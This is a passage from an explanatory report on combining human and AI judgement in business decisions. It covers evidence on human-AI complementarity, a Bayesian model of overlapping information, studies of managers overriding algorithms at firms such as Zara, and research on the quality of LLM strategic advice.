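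The average also calls for caution because the experiments predate almost all business use of LLMs. Of the 370 effect sizes, 164 came from studies of crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks, and the experimental settings may not resemble how firms use AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its output and a person then made the final decision. That is the simplest sequential structure, so the average is weak evidence about the other ways of combining judgements.

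Only three of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In one, by Lee and colleagues, physical therapists corrected the factors that an AI system used to assess patients. The system reached 93 per cent accuracy with the corrections, compared with 87 per cent without them and 75 per cent for the therapists alone. In another, Hemmer and colleagues built a model that passed on images when it predicted that a person would do better, much as in learning to defer. This raised accuracy to 84 per cent, from 75 per cent for the AI and 67 per cent for people. In the third, by Lai and colleagues, people edited AI summaries, and the results were slightly worse than summaries that people wrote themselves. The average effect over the three was +0.22, but the interval is too wide to show whether dividing the task in advance helps.

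### What later studies add

The yearly averages in the 2024 meta-analysis gave some grounds for optimism. Human-AI pairs scored −0.56 against the better of the two in studies from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in the first half of 2023. If the trend had continued, pairs would now be comfortably ahead.

It does not seem to have done so. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it had covered 420 peer-reviewed papers with 1,955 effect sizes. Human-AI pairs scored +0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against whichever of the two did better alone, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The two sets of studies hardly overlap, so this is a real second test, although the same three researchers ran it with much the same statistical method.

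The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes. The other nine-tenths had no score for the AI alone to compare with, so most researchers, like the lender in its pilot, have tested only the lenient standard. The automation may also have introduced errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from another company agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions at the first screening and 83 per cent at the full reading. Because peer review takes time, most of the AI systems tested were probably older than those firms use now.

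*AutoAnalysis* also found better results, by both standards, where people and AI divided the work. This fits the handful of earlier experiments, but studies that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test. MIT Sloan quotes Vaccaro as saying that people excel at subtasks that require understanding context, and AI at those that are repetitive, high-volume or data-driven.

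The 2024 result may instead reflect how little chance the experiments gave people to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions where participants got this feedback. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, human–AI pairs averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither average is clearly different from zero, and the interval for the difference between them just includes zero. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its output.

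No study in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those ten papers may explain the result. If Berger and colleagues are right, the meta-analysis is too pessimistic about work in which people soon see how their decisions turned out, such as ordering milk, but less so about acquisitions, where feedback takes years.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found complementarity in a business task. People who made stock decisions with an LLM's support did better than people who had only a conventional ordering algorithm, and better than a fully automated system. According to the paper, however, an average can show complementarity even when no individual does.

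In an invented example, an AI system scores 70. One manager scores 90 alone and 88 with the AI, while another scores 40 alone and 69 with it. The managers average 65 alone and 78.5 with the AI, so the pairs appear to beat both. But neither pair beats its better member, and the average would rise to 80 if the firm let the first manager work alone and replaced the second with the AI. A firm should therefore compare each person's results with and without the system before it gives everyone the same process.

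### Counting the same facts twice

These studies show that human–AI pairs often do worse than the better of the two alone, but not why. One possible reason is that the person and the AI know many of the same things, and the person doesn't allow for that overlap. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work this out mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

Suppose the pump maker wants to estimate how much a merger would save each year. The model measures the quality of an estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors (their average squared size, if the estimate is not biased). An estimate that is typically off by €1 million has an error variance of 1 and a precision of 1. If it is typically off by €500,000, the variance is 0.25 and the precision is 4. The precisions of independent estimates add up, so combining two estimates with precisions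 of 1 and 2 gives a precision of 3.

Before anyone studies this merger, experience with similar ones provides a rough estimate, called the prior, with precision $\tau_0$. The manager's facts have precision $\tau_H$, and the AI's facts have precision $\tau_A$. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's facts that the manager already has, which can be very different from the share of the manager's facts that the AI has.

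Amin and colleagues then assume that the manager treats the AI's estimate as if it were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. If both have read the competitor's accounts, the manager takes the AI's agreement as confirmation, though part of it is the same information coming back. The manager weights each source by its precision, which would be correct if there were no overlap. With $P$ standing for the sum of all three precisions, the expected squared error, which the model calls the loss, is

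$$\text{loss of the pair}=\frac{1}{P}+2\lambda\cdot\frac{\tau_A}{P^2}$$

The first term is what the loss would be if the sources were independent. The second is the extra loss from overlap, which arises because a misleading fact that both parties rely on pushes both estimates in the same direction.

Let the prior and the manager each have a precision of 1 and the AI a precision of 2. The manager alone has a loss of $1/(1+1)=0.5$, and the AI alone has a loss of $1/(1+2)\approx 0.333$. For the pair, $P$ is 4, so the loss is

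$$\frac14+\frac{2\times\lambda\times 2}{16}=0.25+0.25\lambda$$

The pair therefore beats the AI only if $\lambda$ is below one third. Suppose the AI has 20 equally informative facts and the manager has ten. The overlap then cannot exceed one half, because the manager can share at most ten of the AI's 20 facts. The last column of the table shows the loss for an ideal manager who knows how large the overlap is and adjusts the weights for it.

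| Facts that both have | Overlap $\lambda$ | Loss if the manager ignores the overlap | Loss if the manager allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.313 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.338 | 0.321 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.333 |

If fewer than four of the manager's ten facts are new to the AI, the firm would do better to use the AI's estimate alone. In the bottom row, the manager knows nothing that the AI doesn't, but the pair's loss of 0.375 is still well below the manager's own 0.5, so a firm that applied only the lenient standard would count the pair as a success.

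A weak AI system can even fail the lenient standard, leaving the pair worse than the manager alone. If the AI has only five facts and the manager already knows four of them, the pair's loss is 0.528, compared with 0.5 for the manager alone. This can happen only when the manager already knows more than half of the AI's facts. If there is any overlap and the manager keeps ignoring it, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than the pair does. With an overlap of one quarter, this happens once the AI's precision passes about 2.6. A manager who correctly allowed for the overlap would never make the AI's estimate worse.

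The model has not been fitted to any data, and it assumes that managers know exactly how precise each source is, which real managers do not. It also assumes that no single fact outweighs all the others. In the pump maker's case, the fact that the competitor's largest customer plans to leave might outweigh the rest. A director who knows this and little else could improve on an AI system that has read everything, so counting facts is only a rough guide to what a person can add.

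### Where a manager adds most

If the model is broadly right, a manager adds most by bringing facts the AI lacks and least by rereading the same data. A director with two free days before the vote on the €120 million purchase should probably spend them visiting the competitor's factory or talking to its customers. Rereading the accounts may make the director surer of the AI's conclusion without making that conclusion more likely to be true. It can still catch an error in how the AI read the accounts, but it doesn't count as a second opinion.

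*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of finding new facts, alongside overlap, among the things that designers of human-AI systems should consider. A sales director who speaks to customers every week picks up new facts at almost no cost, whereas a finance director may need to commission a study. A firm could compare these costs when deciding whom to pair with the AI.

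The people who build or choose the system can also reduce the overlap. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss, and designing screens that separate new information from what the user already knows. A company that uses a general-purpose LLM can't retrain it, but it can ask the LLM for the facts behind an estimate and have managers mark the ones they already knew. If they mark nearly all of them, the AI's agreement should not make them much more confident.

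Managers can also create overlap by typing what they know into a prompt. Suppose the sales director tells the system that the competitor's largest customer may leave, and the system lowers its estimate of the competitor's value from €120 million to €95 million. If the director then takes off another €25 million for the same reason, the firm has counted that fact twice and may lose the deal to a higher bidder. The board can avoid this by recording, next to each estimate, which private facts the system was given.

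## When should managers be free to overrule the AI?

A manager who knows an important fact that the AI doesn't can improve a decision by overruling the AI. Managers also overrule AI systems out of habit, on a hunch, or because a different decision would suit them personally. The firm usually can't tell these overrides apart when they happen, so if it allows the good ones, it will get the others too.

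Suppose a retailer's managers overrule its pricing system 100 times in a year. Forty of the overrides gain $10,000 each and 60 lose $8,000 each, so the firm loses $80,000 overall. In 40 of the 100 cases, the manager knows a local fact that the system lacks, such as the closure of a rival shop. Thirty of these overrides gain money and ten lose it, so the firm would gain $220,000 if it allowed only these. The other 60, with ten gains and 50 losses, cost it $300,000.

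With the amounts in this example, overrides break even when 44 per cent of them gain money, so the company could still profit from them overall if slightly more than half lost money.

### Old habits at Zara

At the fashion chain Zara, one manager in each country is responsible for clearance prices. In 2008 Zara tested software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that would bring in the most revenue. In a pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. But when Zara introduced it more widely, managers often departed from its recommendations. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) uses the company's records to investigate why.

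In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed the software's price recommendations 61 per cent of the time in the 34 countries where Zara ran its own stores, and 46 per cent of the time in the 22 countries with franchises. When they overruled it, they typically cut a price the software had recommended leaving alone. The managers' bonuses rose with revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to prefer lower prices.

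Habit seems to explain much of why managers overrode the software. Before it arrived, they cut a price if the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. They also cut prices to merge two price categories, which left them with fewer prices to set. Neither practice maximises revenue, since leaving some stock unsold can bring in more, but both continued. Managers of Zara's own stores were 0.9 percentage points more likely to override for each extra week the stock would take to sell out, and 2.6 points more likely for each extra price category. Franchise managers reacted to slow-selling stock in much the same way, but extra categories made them slightly less likely to override, perhaps because they left more to the software when they had more prices to set.

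In summer 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, but this had no clear effect. A year later it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so that they could tell whether a number was good. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. It rose by 15 points among the quarter of managers who had followed the software least and fell by nearly five points among the quarter who had followed it most. Part of that pattern may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme figures to be less extreme the next time.

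Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment, and something else that affected only the franchises may have contributed. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured how often managers followed the software, but not what each override cost. The evidence that following it paid comes mainly from the 2008 pilot. But the software already had the stock levels and the number of price categories, so overrides that only responded to these added no private information.

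### When merchants know better

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, tested overrides at a car-parts retailer whose software chose products to remove from particular stores. The merchants, who manage the product range, could decide to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15 per cent of the stores and the merchant in the rest. Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in the growth stage. This may be because merchants learn about a new part from suppliers and garages before it has much sales history, whereas the software has years of data on an old one.

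*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the opposite overall result at a chain of car-parts shops. When merchants could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, profitability was 4.92 per cent higher than under full automation. One possible reason is that these merchants corrected an input and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm, while those in the 2020 experiment replaced the software's conclusion. A merchant may know that a large garage is about to order a part, but not how many each shop should stock. However, neither experiment compared the two kinds of override, and the decisions also differed in other ways.

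In the web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues sort 17,476 products into ten equal groups by total margin the year before. The top two groups account for 97 per cent of the net gain, and in three of the lower groups the merchants' changes reduced profit. If the retailer had allowed changes only in the top three groups, the net gain would have been about 7 per cent larger. But those groups were chosen after the results were known, so the same rule might do less well the next year. The merchants' changes also reduced the squared error of the forecasts by about 60 per cent for growth products, and hardly at all for established ones.

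The appendix also gives a condition for when a change to a forecast reduces its error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the algorithm's forecast and $\eta$ the amount by which the merchant changes it. If neither is biased, what matters is the variance of the remaining error:

$$\text{var}(\varepsilon+\eta)=\text{var}(\varepsilon)+\text{var}(\eta)+2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

The covariance measures how far the changes go with or against the algorithm's errors. It is negative if merchants tend to raise forecasts that are too low and reduce those that are too high. The variance of the changes always adds error, so the merchant improves the forecast only if

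$$\text{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)<-\tfrac12\,\text{var}(\eta)$$

A merchant can therefore have real private information and still make the forecast worse. In the experiment, the variance of the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the error and the covariance term subtracted 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

By these figures, the merchants gave slightly too much weight to what they knew. Multiplying every change by the best single factor, 2,065 divided by 2,361 or about 0.87, would have improved the reduction in error only from about 1,770 to about 1,810. Other managers may know something useful but overreact to it much more. Suppose their changes have a variance of 100 and a covariance of −40 with the algorithm's errors. In full, the changes add $100-80=20$ to the error. At half the size, they reduce it by 15, because the variance falls from 100 to 25 while the covariance term only shrinks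 from −80 to −40.

Merchants at a parts chain may be better at adjusting forecasts than most people. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped. Optimism about sales may explain the difference. A firm could check upward adjustments more strictly.

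The value of an override also depends on what the manager is overruling. Columbia Business School describes a company whose sales staff could depart from its list prices. An analysis using the same information as those list prices estimated that optimising prices for each market could have raised profits by up to 27 per cent over what the staff achieved. The estimate did not come from a trial, but it suggests that managers who improve on a crude price list may do worse than a good pricing model, so a firm should review its override rules whenever it replaces the system.

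### Hiring against the test score

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Staff turnover is a serious problem for such firms, and half of the workers whose jobs had ended had stayed 99 days or less. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and people hired using the test stayed about 25 per cent longer. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The paper calls it an exception when a manager hires a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one is not hired.

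"Discretion in Hiring" judges managers' exceptions by their results, because the data don't show what a manager knew about an applicant. If managers make exceptions only when they know better than the test, those who make more exceptions should hire better workers. If they hire worse workers, at least some of the exceptions must come from bias or mistakes. The data cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires after the test was introduced. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time, compared with others at the same location.

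Firms sometimes hired applicants a month or more after passing them over, which allows a more direct comparison with the people chosen first. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red one, and yellow applicants about 12 per cent longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4 per cent longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Managers might have accepted shorter service in return for faster workers. There is no sign of this in the figures for output per hour, although they exist for only about a quarter of the people hired.

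The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire is wrongly counted as an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this error is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks. The recruiters in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

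### A better AI and a lazier manager

The rules on overriding the AI affect how hard managers look for information, which partly determines what they know. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this mathematically. A firm chooses among several projects, one of which is best for the firm and another best for the manager. The AI finds the firm's best project with probability $E$. The manager is more likely to learn what the projects are worth if they put in more effort, but they would rather avoid effort.

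If the manager holds the decision right, they pick their own favourite when they have found it and otherwise accept the AI's choice. If the AI holds the right, its choice stands, and the firm turns to the manager's proposal only when the AI finds nothing. Let $b$ be what the manager gains from their favourite project, and $\beta$ the fraction of this that they gain from the firm's best one. The manager's reward for finding out more is then

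$$\text{manager decides: } (1-\beta E)\,b \qquad\quad \text{AI decides: } (1-E)\,b$$

When managers have the final say, their effort can get them their favourite option instead of the AI's choice, whereas when the AI decides, their effort matters only if the AI fails. Since $\beta$ is at most 1, managers work at least as hard when they decide. Under both arrangements, they work less as the AI improves.

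An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect the firm. Suppose the firm's best project is worth 100 to it and the manager's favourite is worth 90, with $b = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Assume also that extra effort gets harder at a rate that makes the manager's chance of success equal to the reward given by the formulas.

| AI finds the best project | Manager succeeds, if manager decides | Result for the firm | Manager succeeds, if AI decides | Result for the firm |
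|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 80% | 72.0 | 80% | 72.0 |
| 20% | 72% | 70.4 | 64% | 66.1 |
| 40% | 64% | 72.0 | 48% | 65.9 |
| 60% | 56% | 76.8 | 32% | 71.5 |
| 80% | 48% | 84.8 | 16% | 82.9 |
| 90% | 44% | 90.0 | 8% | 90.7 |

Giving the final say to an AI that succeeds 60 per cent of the time leaves the firm slightly worse off than having no AI, because the manager largely stops looking. A firm may therefore rationally prefer a less accurate AI, or none. With these numbers, the manager should have the final say until the AI succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. Athey and colleagues also find cases where a firm would want a biased AI, because a manager who dislikes its choices works harder to avoid them. Firms seem unlikely to do this openly.

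In this basic version of the model, the AI either finds the right project or proposes nothing. An LLM nearly always proposes something, so the manager also has to notice when the proposal is wrong. A drop in the manager's effort therefore does more harm than the table shows.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction by paying 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI of different quality. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, says the recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability and the data came from an international test of adult skills. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and made worse judgements than those with the weaker AI. Only the recruiters with the weaker AI improved as they went along.

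The experiment supports the claim that a better AI makes people less careful, but it is less clear whether a firm should buy the weaker AI. Collins reasonably asks in his subtitle whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. For complementarity, a recruiter with the weaker AI would also have to beat the better AI working alone. If they can't, the firm would get more accurate judgements from the better AI alone.

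Reviewing 44 résumés is also too short a task to show whether people lose a skill over years of working with AI. But the lack of improvement is still worrying, because a firm that relies on experienced managers to catch the AI's errors needs its junior staff to gain experience.

People could save effort safely if they knew which tasks the AI does badly, but those tasks may be hard to identify. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 knowledge workers at the Boston Consulting Group, found that AI help improved people's work on some consulting tasks and made it worse on others that seemed about equally hard. A manager who pays attention only when a question looks difficult may therefore miss the AI's mistakes on questions that look easy.

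### Rules for overriding

A firm can let managers override the AI freely, ask them for a written reason, limit how far they may depart from its recommendation, allow overrides only in named categories, or send each override to a second person. The table applies these rules to the 100 overrides from the beginning of the section. The assumptions about how people respond are invented, and different assumptions would change how the rules rank.

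| Rule | Assumed effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | All 100 go ahead | −$80,000 |
| Written reason | Managers drop half of the overrides without a local fact and a tenth of those with one | +$48,000 |
| Limit on size | Every gain and loss is half as large | −$40,000 |
| Named categories | Only the 40 with a local fact go ahead | +$220,000 |
| Second person | They approve 80 per cent of those that would gain and 30 per cent of those that would lose | +$176,000, before the cost of 100 reviews |

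The simplest rule is to let managers overrule the AI whenever they choose. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products, and managers watch the results and can step in, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe. In the model by Athey and colleagues, managers with this freedom work hardest. But the rule also allows all habitual overrides, like those Zara's managers made.

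*Against Your Better Judgment?*, which draws on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, argues that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited managers' adjustments, required written reasons for them and checked the results. This advice is based on established forecasting principles, not on a trial of these measures. A useful reason names a fact that someone can check. "Sales are slow" is no reason to overrule a system that already has the sales figures, but "the shop opposite closes on Friday" may be a good one. However, managers can decide first and find a reason later, and a busy manager may follow a bad recommendation to avoid the paperwork.

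In the table, limiting the size of overrides reduces the loss but doesn't produce a gain. A size limit can do better for numerical forecasts if managers overreact, as in the earlier example where halving their changes made them useful. It also protects the firm against a single disastrous override, but prevents a manager from responding fully when something drastic has happened. A firm can instead limit the number of overrides. Hoffman and colleagues mention this option, particularly for managers who make many exceptions, but warn that it could demoralise managers and would be bad for those with valuable information.

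Named categories do best in the table because the firm is assumed to know which managers have a local fact. In practice, some managers will claim to have one when they don't. If half of the other 60 overrides get through this way, with the usual share of gains and losses, the result falls from $220,000 to $70,000. Categories the firm can verify itself, such as new products or the highest-margin ones, are harder to abuse. The two experiments with car parts suggest that these are sensible categories for a car-parts retailer. Outside the categories, though, managers have less reason to keep looking for problems.

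A second person reviewing overrides can catch those that serve the manager's own interests, but the review adds delay and expense, so it suits large decisions better than small ones such as the price of a shirt. If possible, the reviewer should hear the reason for the override without being told who proposed it, because they may hesitate to contradict a superior.

Whatever rule a firm chooses, it needs to measure whether overrides improve decisions, and by how much. It can do as the car-parts retailer did and follow the AI in a random share of the cases that managers wanted to change. The results would show which managers should have more freedom, and in which kinds of case. This costs little for a chain with thousands of stores.

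### From shop prices to acquisitions

A board cannot run that experiment on an acquisition, and there is little direct evidence on executives who overrule AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* comes closest, with a study of 140 senior US executives who learned that an AI system had recommended a hypothetical investment in a new technology. Some executives invested up to 18 per cent more than others on the same advice, depending on their decision-making style.

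The article distinguishes sceptics, interactors and delegators. Sceptics prefer to keep control and do not follow the AI's recommendation, interactors weigh it against their own view, and delegators largely leave the decision to the AI. Delegators may do so partly to have something to blame if the investment fails, and may take too much risk as a result. The article advises firms to bring in a colleague who is not directly involved in the decision.

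No real money was at stake, and the investment had no known right answer, so the study can't show whether the sceptics or the delegators decided better. The differences might also have little to do with AI, since every executive got the same recommendation and a cautious person may invest less whoever gives the advice. But if the amount a firm invests depends this much on who decides, there is a good case for asking more than one person.

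The percentages from shops and call centres depend on the particular software and products, so they do not carry over to acquisitions, but the reasons behind them may. Merchants did best with new products, where the software had little history to learn from. An acquisition offers even less, which suggests that a board should overrule an AI more readily than a shop manager should. However, a chief executive who wants to run a bigger company has a stronger personal interest in the decision than a recruiter does. Zara's managers could also see their revenue every week, whereas a board that habitually overpays for competitors may not find out for years.

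A board also differs from a retailer because it has to vote on every case. A retailer with thousands of prices can reasonably ask managers for reasons only when they depart from the AI. If directors have to write down their reasons only when they vote against the AI, agreeing with it becomes easier and over-reliance more likely. For a €120 million purchase, the pump maker can ask every director for reasons, whichever way they vote.

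The sales director's conversation with the buyer at the competitor's largest customer would be a good reason to overrule a recommendation to buy. It is specific, recent and possible to check, and it does not appear in the accounts. A director's feeling that the market has peaked is harder to assess, though it may rest on something the director can name if asked. Before voting, the board could check whether the customer is leaving. If the customer is, the board could correct the sales forecast, as the merchants did in the 2025 experiment, and see whether the AI still recommends the purchase.

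## How good is AI advice on strategic questions?

The pump maker's board would want to know how good AI strategic advice usually is before deciding how much weight to give the recommendation. Strategic questions rarely have a known right answer, so researchers have asked investors to rate an LLM's business plans, tested whether a model's advice changes from one company to another, and occasionally followed businesses whose owners had an AI adviser. So far, LLMs have looked better in investors' ratings than in real businesses' results.

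### Business plans from entrepreneurs and from GPT-3.5

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, started from 309 applications to a European accelerator, a programme that gave young companies €30,000, mentoring and office space. After removing applications that were incomplete or in the local language, they drew ten at random, five that had been accepted and five that had been rejected. Each application described a problem, a solution, the market and a way to reach customers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest.

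In February 2024, 250 people in the United States with experience of investing in start-ups or private companies rated the ten businesses. For each business, they saw either the entrepreneur's plan or the LLM's, chosen at random and unlabelled. The researchers had first used an LLM to correct the spelling and grammar of the entrepreneurs' plans, so that these mistakes would not affect the ratings. The table shows how ratings of the LLM's plans differed from those of the entrepreneurs' plans.

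| Measure | Average for entrepreneurs' plans | Change, all ten | Change, five rejected | Change, five accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, in standard deviations | −0.07 | +0.14 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Would accept the start-up | 57% | +5 points | +7 points | +3 points |
| Would like an introduction | 51% | +3 points | +8 points | −2 points |
| Stated likelihood of investing, 0 to 100 | 46.7 | +2.6 | +5.9 | −0.8 |

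The LLM's overall advantage is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score for an LLM's plan would be higher than one for an entrepreneur's plan about 54 per cent of the time. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the businesses that the accelerator had turned down. For the five it had accepted, GPT-3.5 did about as well as the entrepreneurs, which is still surprising for a model that was already dated. Csaszar and colleagues used it because no other LLM at the time could take in such long prompts.

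However, the entrepreneurs had already done the framing by finding problems that somebody might pay to solve, which GPT-3.5 never had to do. The 2,500 ratings also cover only ten businesses, so ten others might have given a different result.

### Scores from an LLM and from investors

In their second study, Csaszar and colleagues tested whether an LLM can not only write plans but also judge them. They used plans that venture capitalists and angel investors (people who put their own money into young firms) had scored for a business school's start-up competition. Of 731 plans from ten rounds, the researchers kept the 138 that relied on text alone, each scored by three to five judges. GPT-3.5 scored each of these plans three times on the judges' ten criteria, and the researchers averaged the results.

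The correlation between the LLM's scores and the judges' was 0.52 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). By criterion, it was highest for the financials (0.57) and the team (0.46), and lowest for how innovative the idea was (0.21) and whether customers needed the product (0.24). An LLM may therefore be a better substitute for an investor when assessing a plan's figures than when judging whether the idea is new.

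Csaszar and colleagues also point out that the LLM agreed with the judges more than the judges agreed with one another, by 0.51 to 0.25. This comparison favours the LLM. The higher figure compares two averages, and an average is less erratic than a single judge's score. If two single judges agree at 0.25, a standard formula gives the agreement to expect between the averages of two separate panels of four:

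$$\frac{4\times 0.25}{1+3\times 0.25}\approx 0.57$$

By this reckoning, GPT-3.5 came close to what a second panel of four investors would have managed.

Csaszar and colleagues suggest that investors could use AI to screen large numbers of plans. But at a correlation of 0.52, if both sets of scores follow bell curves, the LLM's top tenth would contain only about a third of the plans in the judges' top tenth. A second panel of investors would do little better, at about 37 per cent. An investor who uses either to draw up a shortlist should expect to lose many plans that the judges would have rated highly.

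### Why an investor's rating is not a business result

Nobody in either study built a company from the LLM's plans, so no one knows whether the plans would have made money. The evaluators in the accelerator study had no money at stake when they rated how likely they were to invest. They rated the businesses the accelerator had accepted about half a standard deviation above those it had rejected, which Csaszar and colleagues take as a sign that the ratings are informative. But the accelerator's decision was also an opinion about a plan, so this shows only that two groups of investors have similar tastes.

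Professional investors' tastes may be partly wrong, since many start-ups they back fail. LLMs learn from a lot of text about start-ups, including pitches and advice on writing them, and could learn what appeals to investors without learning what works. A plan also leaves out much of what determines whether a company succeeds, such as whether the founders can hire good engineers and what competitors do next.

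A better strategy may not bring higher profits. If three pump makers use the same model and it leads them all to the same excellent acquisition, they will bid against each other, and most of the gain will go to the seller. Csaszar and colleagues argue that profit depends on competition as well as on the quality of a firm's choices. If AI stopped improving, they expect it to become a standard tool like Excel, which gives no firm an advantage because every firm has it. While it keeps improving, firms that adopt it quickly may get ahead for a time. If it surpassed the best human strategists, profits would go to firms with assets that others cannot copy, such as patents or a well-known brand. Csaszar and colleagues describe all of this as conjecture.

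### Search, representation and aggregation

Csaszar and colleagues organise the possible effects of AI around three processes, one of which is search, or trying out solutions until one is good enough. AI makes search much faster, because a company can generate and score hundreds of ideas before spending money on any of them. It is less certain that the ideas get better. They expect AI of the kind available in 2024 to produce proposals about as good as those in business plan competitions, clustered around subjects that the training texts cover well. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article on what LLMs can do in strategy, gives a related reason for caution. People write about breakthroughs after making them, but it doesn't follow that one can find the next breakthrough by mining text.

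Representation means building a simplified model of a problem and using it to find an answer. Porter's Five Forces, for example, reduces an industry to its existing rivals, new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. Csaszar and colleagues suspect that the framework has only five forces because managers would struggle with many more. An AI system could use hundreds of factors and might predict better where it has enough past cases to learn from.

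An LLM can also help people look at a business in a different way. Csaszar and colleagues recall how Merrill Lynch imagined running a bank like a supermarket, and note that a model can produce such comparisons for any company with almost no effort. The pump maker could ask what it would look like if it rented out pumping capacity by the hour. This is a modest use of AI, but it helps with framing, which people did themselves in the accelerator study.

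Aggregation means combining several imperfect judgements. An LLM can simulate a crowd of customers or a panel of advisers, and Csaszar and colleagues cite research in which simulated voters and shoppers answered much like real ones. It is still unclear which simulated people to include and how to combine their answers, though Csaszar and colleagues cite early work on this by Doshi and colleagues, among others. However, advisers simulated by the same model are not independent of one another.

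An LLM may be better suited to the role of devil's advocate, someone assigned to attack a plan. Csaszar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a plan for a business school with a new focus on technology, and it produced 15 objections, including trouble with accreditation and a curriculum that would soon be out of date. People can check an objection themselves, so it can be useful even if the model would be a poor judge of the whole plan. An LLM can also contradict a chief executive without risking a career.

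### The same advice for different companies

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, tested how far an LLM's advice depends on who is asking. They had seven models choose between two options in each of seven strategic dilemmas, and varied the company and the wording of the question. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, lists GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the models and reports 15,000 simulations.

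The dilemmas were whether to explore new business or exploit the existing one, centralise or decentralise, plan for the short or the long term, compete or collaborate, change radically or step by step, differentiate or sell a commodity, and automate work or use AI to support workers. According to Levina's summary for NYU Stern, the models "almost uniformly" recommended the same fashionable strategies, favouring differentiation, supporting workers and the long term. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, they differed noticeably only on exploring or exploiting, where ChatGPT tended to recommend new business and others the existing one. When the researchers did not force a choice, the models often recommended both options.

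Romasanta and colleagues report that better prompts and more detail about the company had only a limited effect. AI Marketing Insights' newsletter, *Weekly AI Marketing Brief*, puts the shift from added detail at about 11 per cent but does not explain what the percentage measures. The researchers think the leanings come from the training text, where "differentiation" and "collaboration" sound good and "commoditization" sounds bad.

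The dilemmas had no known right answers, so the results don't measure how often the advice was wrong. Differentiation may well suit most companies. The labels may also have influenced the advice. Many executives have grown rich by having the lowest costs, but few would choose to "sell a commodity" if the option were described that way.

What a uniform answer does show is that the advice contains little information about the company asking. In an invented example, differentiation is right for 70 per cent of companies. One adviser recommends it to everybody and is right 70 per cent of the time. A second adviser studies each company and gets 65 per cent of them right, whichever strategy suits them. The first is right more often, but its recommendation leaves the chance that differentiation suits a particular company at 70 per cent, where it was before. When the second adviser recommends differentiation,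 the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.65}{0.7\times 0.65+0.3\times 0.35}\approx 0.81$$

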